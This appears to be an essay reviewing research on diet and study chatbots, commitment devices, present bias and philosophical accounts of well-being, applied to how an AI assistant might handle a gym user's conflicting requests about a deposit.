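In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 81 people to one of three versions of a diet chatbot for seven weeks in 2024. The basic version summarised each user's food diary with fixed templates. The second used the language model Llama 3 8B to reword these messages, and the third added counselling that could reflect on a user's difficulty, offer comfort, present the problem more positively and suggest a next step. In a separate test, people had judged the reworded messages more natural 72 per cent of the time.

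The more natural wording did not make people eat better. Across six measures of diet, only one of the 18 comparisons between groups was statistically significant, and that one could easily be due to chance. With about 27 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and a newer model might do better. Still, we would expect this result if the wording of the feedback wasn't the main obstacle.

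Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, argue that general-purpose models often push users towards action before they have decided whether they want to change. Their own system, CounselLLM, uses techniques from motivational interviewing. It asks open questions, reflects the answers back and affirms what the person has already managed. After talking to it, people who were unsure about changing their diet had a stronger intention to change it immediately, although their knowledge hadn't changed. An information-cost model would not predict that. But the study measured intentions, so it doesn't show that this approach would help the gym user, who already has them.

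*Bloom* (2025) describes another coach based on motivational interviewing, this one for physical activity. Its four-week field study with 54 people compares the whole system with a version that has no language model. This comparison can show whether the coach helps, but not whether it helps because it explains less and asks more.

### Tools that act on a stated intention

Some recent tools ask the user what she intends to do instead of giving her an explanation. The Intent Assistant that Choi, Kim and colleagues built asks a user to type her intention, such as "study", and then asks two questions to make it more specific. A language model checks her screen every two seconds and sends a polite notification when she seems to have strayed from that intention.

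Twenty-two people used the assistant for a week, a simpler tool for another week, and a program that only recorded their activity for a third, in random order. The simpler tool had people enter an intention and repeated it every 25 minutes, whatever they were doing. People were off task 10.4 per cent of the time with the assistant and 16.6 per cent with the simpler tool. They also rated themselves as keeping closer to their intentions with the assistant, at 4.44 out of 5 compared with 4.23 for the simpler tool.

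The first of these measures may overstate the assistant's benefit, because the same language model judged when people were off task and sent the notifications. Participants found the assistant more disruptive than either alternative, and they marked 50 of the 161 notifications they gave feedback on as mistaken. The benefits may have come from reminding people who had forgotten what they meant to do, so the trial doesn't show that the assistant overcame anyone's impatience.

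Other tools restrict what the user can do. Lukoff and colleagues explain that strict blocks reduce screen time more but frustrate people, who may abandon the tool, and that weak blocks are easy to get round. Their app, SwitchTube, let people watch YouTube in a mode that opens with a search box or one that opens with recommendations. For three weeks, 46 Americans tried each mode alone and a version that let them switch between the two. The switchable version gave them a greater sense of control and more satisfaction, and brought their viewing closer to their goals. An assistant that treated every hour of video as a lapse would misunderstand most of the people in an earlier survey by Lukoff and colleagues, in which about half of people's goals for changing their YouTube use concerned what they watched and only a third concerned how much.

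*Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (Meenakshi V, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an online course in India that went further and made booking compulsory. Students could enter the course only during a two-hour slot they had reserved. Anyone who was active for at least 90 per cent of the slot could book another for the same day. In 25 days, 317 students made 1,862 bookings. They attended 86.8 per cent of the booked slots, counting anything over a minute of study as attendance, but studied for at least half the slot in only 54.9 per cent.

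Among 180 students who were active before and after the booking scheme began, study days rose from 1.01 to 1.33 a week. But the scheme started five weeks into the course and had no randomized comparison group, so these 180 may have been the keenest students. Across all 810 students who had also taken an earlier course without booking, the estimated effect was practically zero, mainly because most had finished before the scheme began.

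Students made 87.5 per cent of their bookings on the day itself, and they kept 89 per cent of those, compared with 74 per cent of bookings made a day ahead. The prediction that the impatient gym user will go more often if she chooses in advance assumed she couldn't cancel, so these figures don't contradict it. A student who ignored a booking lost two hours from her allowance of study time, but nothing forced her to study, so when the slot arrived, an impatient student faced much the same choice as before.

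Just inviting people to plan may do even less. Meenakshi V and colleagues cite an experiment in which Baker, Evans and Dee randomly invited some of 18,043 online students to schedule their lectures in advance and found no improvement in how long they persisted. But in another study they cite, students who set themselves a daily time limit studied 24 per cent more and were 40 per cent more likely to complete the course. An assistant can't assume that every explanation, or every arrangement called a commitment, will work.

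### When to stop explaining

An assistant can stop answering each lapse with more explanation before it knows why the user lapses. It should explain once, ask a few questions to check that she understood, and record how much it expects her behaviour to change. If she answers correctly, it should explain again only when it has a new fact or she asks. If she then lapses as often as before, it should expect explanations to change her behaviour less, instead of assuming that it chose the wrong words.

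The gym user's assistant should probably ask a question next. *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (2025) recommends that a model acting as a counsellor avoid giving advice without permission and encourage clients to find their own solutions, which protects their autonomy and reduces resistance. The assistant could ask whether she still wants to go, whether something else gets in the way, and whether she would like to try a different arrangement or leave the subject for a month. If she doesn't reply, it should send fewer messages, because her silence is weak evidence of whether she values exercise.

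If she wants to continue, the assistant could propose a short experiment. It would randomly schedule twenty evenings in advance, ten for which she decides the day before whether to go and ten for which she decides that evening. If she decides a day ahead to go, she puts down a small deposit, which she gets back if she goes or is ill. If she is impatient, she should choose to go on about eight of the ten evenings when she decides early and about two of the ten when she decides late. The assistant should count how often she chooses to go, not how often she attends, because a deposit could make almost anyone keep a booking.

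She can know all of this beforehand without spoiling the test, because choosing early can work even if she expects it. Knowing the purpose may still make her try harder for a while, so the assistant should wait a few weeks before trusting the result. She should be able to see the figures, end the experiment whenever she likes, and decide whether to keep the early bookings.

If neither the facts nor the timing makes a difference, the assistant should ask her what an evening at the gym is like. She may dislike the changing rooms, or much prefer cycling.

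## What users would endorse on reflection

Suppose instead that she likes the gym well enough. On Sunday she gives her assistant $20 and tells it to keep the money if she misses Wednesday's session. On Wednesday evening she asks for the money back because she would rather stay at home. The assistant's designers want it to follow her *endorsement on reflection*, meaning what she would approve given enough information and time to think. Her two requests conflict, and the assistant's model of her behaviour affects which one it treats as her considered view.

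In an information-cost model, reflection means lowering the information cost, λ. The ideal reflective user is the same user with λ at zero, who knows exactly what each session is worth and goes whenever it is worthwhile. She has no use for the deposit, because it could only make her go on evenings when she would be right to stay at home. An assistant with this model would therefore treat Sunday's request as a mistake. On Wednesday it would explain the benefits again and return the money if the user still wanted to stay at home.

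The impatient user has nothing left to learn about the choice. Going on Wednesday is worth +1.2 to her when she considers it on Sunday and −1.2 that evening. Removing her passing moods as well would sharpen this conflict, because she would always choose to go when she decided a day ahead and always choose to stay at home when she decided that evening.

The assistant's error about explanations has become an error about what the user really wants. This error is harder to detect because nobody ever observes her without information-processing costs, whereas a forecast of her attendance can be proved wrong within a week.

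### The advice of a fully informed self

Philosophers have often defined a person's good as what she would want if she knew enough. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) sets out and criticises Richard Brandt's version, in which a thing is good if a person would desire it after what Brandt calls *cognitive psychotherapy*. In this process, which doesn't require a therapist, she repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that could affect her desires, drawing on the science of her day and on public evidence, and reasons about those facts logically. Nobody may praise or blame her desires during the process.

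Peter Railton treats the informed self as an adviser. He defines a person's good as what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid information about her situation and made no errors of reasoning. The adviser role matters because an informed person may want things for herself that wouldn't suit someone who knows less. A fully informed gym user would have no reason to take a trial session, since she would already know whether she liked the gym, but she might well want her actual self to take one.

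Velleman objects that the same fact can affect a person's desires differently depending on how she represents it. A table of death rates and a film of a heart operation may convey the same risk but leave her with different desires, so "full and vivid information" doesn't determine a single set of wishes.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, the adviser has to know what each is like, and she may be able to learn some of this only by living them. Gwern outlines the difficulty in *Against utilitarianism*. If the adviser goes through the lives in turn and remembers them all, she can't experience any of them as someone who has known only that life would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she will judge each from the inside, and her judgements may disagree. Gwern replies that the argument requires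 an adviser who never errs, and that a less ambitious standard might avoid the problem.

Connie Rosati argues that an adviser who had absorbed all that knowledge might have so little in common with the actual person that the adviser's wishes would carry no more authority than a stranger's. David Enoch asks why the desires should be well informed. We check that a watch is working because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why her actual desires aren't enough.

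Sobel's objection is weak in the gym case, because the user has spent many evenings both there and at home. It would be stronger if the assistant were advising someone on whether to have a child. Velleman's objection applies fully, since the assistant decides how to present the facts. Neither Brandt nor Railton says whether to consult the informed user on Sunday or on Wednesday. Railton does rule out failing to take the means to one's own ends, but on Wednesday evening staying at home serves the ends the user has then.

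### Whether facts alone can remove a motive

Brandt gives the best reason to think more facts could end the conflict, because he expected cognitive psychotherapy to extinguish some desires. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* discusses a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds 60 too far away to worry about. If facts and logic could extinguish her present desire to smoke, they would remove a motive that looks very much like present bias.

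Even so, an information-cost model couldn't have predicted it, because the gym user is already certain of the benefits and picturing them again gives her no information.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism* also objects that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation. His procedure works by weakening associations a person picked up in childhood, so it may show which desires are psychologically healthy without showing which are rational. An assistant that played the user the same film every evening until she felt like going would be training her, even if everything in the film were true.

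The outcome would also depend on which facts she pictured most vividly. If dwelling on the health benefits raises her β from 0.6 to 0.8, going is worth 0.8 × 8 − 6 = +0.4 in the evening, and she goes 60 per cent of the time. But Brandt requires her to picture every relevant fact, including the effort. If that also makes 6 units of effort feel like 6.6, going is worth −0.2 and she goes 45 per cent of the time. The facts are the same in both cases, and they don't determine how vivid each one ought to be.

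Conlon reminded people of values they already knew, and the results offer Brandt's view a little support. But the effect of a reminder didn't outlast the next message, and Brandt's view requires that a desire change and stay changed.

### Choices that rest on a misunderstanding

The economist Douglas Bernheim starts from people's actual choices instead of an ideal self. In the method he and his colleagues describe, an analyst removes the choices that evidence shows to be unreliable and treats the rest, the *welfare-relevant domain*, as a guide to what the person values. The main reason to remove a choice is that the person misunderstood something important about it, such as how much a session would improve her health.

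A poor choice may still pass this test, but another test might catch it. In their view, wrongly removing a sound choice is worse, because it could help justify overruling something a person freely decided.

They also doubt that anyone could prove a person's aims wrong. An experimenter can show that a user thought a session brought 5 units of health when it brings 8. But if a user understood all her options and chose the best by her own criteria, it is much harder to see what evidence could show that she should have had different criteria.

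On Wednesday evening the gym user understands both the effort and the benefit, so her decision to stay at home remains in the domain, as does her decision on Sunday to go. In earlier work with Antonio Rangel, Bernheim counts one option as clearly better only if the person never picks the other when both are available. By that standard, neither going nor staying at home is clearly better for her.

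The method still gives an answer when her choices at different times agree. Suppose we ignore passing moods and keep the effort at 6 units. No matter when she decided, she would stay at home if a session brought less than 6 units of health and go if it brought more than 10. Her choices conflict only between 6 and 10 units.

The domain may even exclude her purchase of the membership, the choice an assistant would most naturally cite as proof that she values exercise. If she was naive about her impatience, she expected to go 88 per cent of the time but has gone only 23 per cent. In that case she was mistaken about what she was buying, so the purchase is poor evidence of what she values. Her choices to spend evenings at home do pass the test.

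### Whether the long-run self should decide

Many economists would side with the gym user's Sunday preference, which is to go on Wednesday. Laibson notes that economists commonly treat present bias as an error and leave it out when they work out what is best for a person. He adds that the person herself agrees whenever all the consequences lie in the future. The gym user still wants to go on Wednesday when Monday and Tuesday come. Even on Wednesday evening, while she is asking for her money back, she wants to go *next* Wednesday. Whichever day she had to set one rule for all future Wednesdays, she would choose to go.

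This is a strong but not decisive argument for keeping the $20. Effort is easy to approve of when it is still days away, and on Sunday she may underestimate how tired she will be. If so, Sunday's choice rests on a misunderstanding. If she has understood everything on both days, Bernheim's standard would require evidence that Wednesday's choice is faulty, and the number of days on which she disagrees with that choice isn't such evidence.

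In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that people have a consistent set of preferences beneath their errors. They criticise *preference purification*, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, appeal to the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this imagined decision-maker an *inner rational agent*, and object that nobody has explained the psychological process by which it would form its preferences.

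Their example is Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. SuperReasoner is a version of Joe with the same feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment, and then he can't rank the two by reasoning. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Correcting all of Joe's errors could therefore leave his inconsistency unchanged.

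Loss aversion raises the same problem. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who owned a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Dislike of losses can explain the gap, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are complicated.

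*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating two meanings of rationality. *Procedural* rationality concerns how a person reasons, and *structural* rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to fit together, we don't need to imagine an agent inside her who reasons perfectly, which answers the psychological objection. But an assistant can't work out from consistency alone which preference to correct. A student could consistently value the mug at $3 or at $7, and the gym user could become consistent by going every Wednesday or by planning to stay at home.

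### What people change when they see a conflict

People might settle such conflicts themselves if somebody pointed them out. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first decided whether they wanted a general rule to determine their choices between lotteries. Under transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets A rather than C. About 85 per cent accepted each of six standard rules, and about 10 per cent accepted rules that reversed them.

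The participants then chose between lotteries themselves, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, they saw each conflict and chose whether to resolve it. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict in place in 37 per cent.

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 per cent as mistakes by people's own standards. However, some participants may have complied with whatever rule was on the screen. Those who had accepted a *reversed* rule changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent of conflicts. An online follow-up with 500 people tested a single, more complicated rule. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule and its reverse equally often, in 31 per cent of conflicts.

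Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering mistakes* and ran a replication with 451 people. They found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules: transitivity, and the rule that removing an option you didn't want shouldn't change your choice. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more demanding rules even when someone points them out.

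Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different design in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They left out the reversed rules, whose presence may have made the standard ones look good by comparison, and let people reconsider all the relevant choices, not just the conflicting ones. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept the choice and rejected the rule. Of the violations that fit either category, nearly 70 per cent were intentional.

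One of their problems shows why a person might break a sensible rule on purpose. A random draw determines which column pays.

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30, but A gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and B only 38 per cent. A is better if only the chances and prizes matter. But if the last column comes up, someone who took A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might choose B while fully understanding the odds, and a learner that counted only the money would classify that choice as an error.

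Herweg and colleagues found that intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for three of their four rules. They did not find this for the rule that this problem tests, which is never to take a lottery with plainly worse chances. They also report that people generally become more consistent with standard theory in other experiments, which let them revisit their choices without teaching them any rules, so reflection does correct some choices.

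Participants could not lose money in any of these lotteries, and none involved delay. The closest evidence on losses comes from Bernheim and colleagues, who found that people stayed almost as cautious after working through the odds. For impatience, Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest applying their method to the rule that people should stick to their plans. Anyone who does this will have to choose when to ask people about the rule, because the Berkeley students who transcribed Greek letters changed their plans when the work came due.

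There may be no neutral day to ask the gym user. On Sunday the effort is still in the future, on Wednesday evening it is immediate, and by Thursday it is over and she may give it too little weight. But the assistant could ask her on Wednesday evening whether it should hold a deposit again next week. If she says yes while asking for tonight's money back, she probably still approves of the arrangement and wants an exception. If she says no, she may have changed her mind about the arrangement itself.

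### Mistaking a considered preference for a bias

An assistant that has learned to look for present bias can make the opposite mistake. Suppose another user is perfectly patient, and an evening at the gym is worth 1.2 units less to her than an evening at home with her daughter. She also goes 23 per cent of the time. If her assistant classed her as impatient and made her go every evening, it would estimate that each session made her 2 units better off, when it would actually make her 1.2 units worse off.

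Letting each user choose a day ahead is much safer. The impatient user would then go 77 per cent of the time, while the patient one would still go 23 per cent of the time. The assistant can offer this without first deciding whether a user is impatient or patient, as long as the user can easily change plans for a good reason.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Infante and colleagues discuss, contrast nudges with rational persuasion, which leaves a person in control of her own evaluations. This gives an assistant good reason to explain first, even if it expects the explanation to have little effect. But repeating the explanation gives the impatient user no more control over her evenings, while a restriction she chooses for herself may.

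Her approval of such an arrangement is also less independent than it looks. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems help to form the preferences they are supposed to serve, and propose that designers judge a system partly by whether people endorse, on reflection, how their wishes have changed. They do not test this framework, but they cite research in which people valued an option more because they had chosen it, and research in which the way people were asked about a preference changed their answer. After a month of deposits, the gym user may say she is glad she went. She may have found out she likes exercise, or she may be justifying a month of effort. Her assistant should compare her answer with what she said before the first deposit, and ask again after a few weeks without deposits.

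The assistant could also have prevented much of Wednesday's difficulty by asking her on Sunday what to do if she changed her mind. She might have told it to return the money if she was ill, keep the money if she just didn't feel like going, and let her end the arrangement at any time with a day's notice. With those instructions, the assistant could keep the $20 on Wednesday and cancel next week's deposit if she asked.
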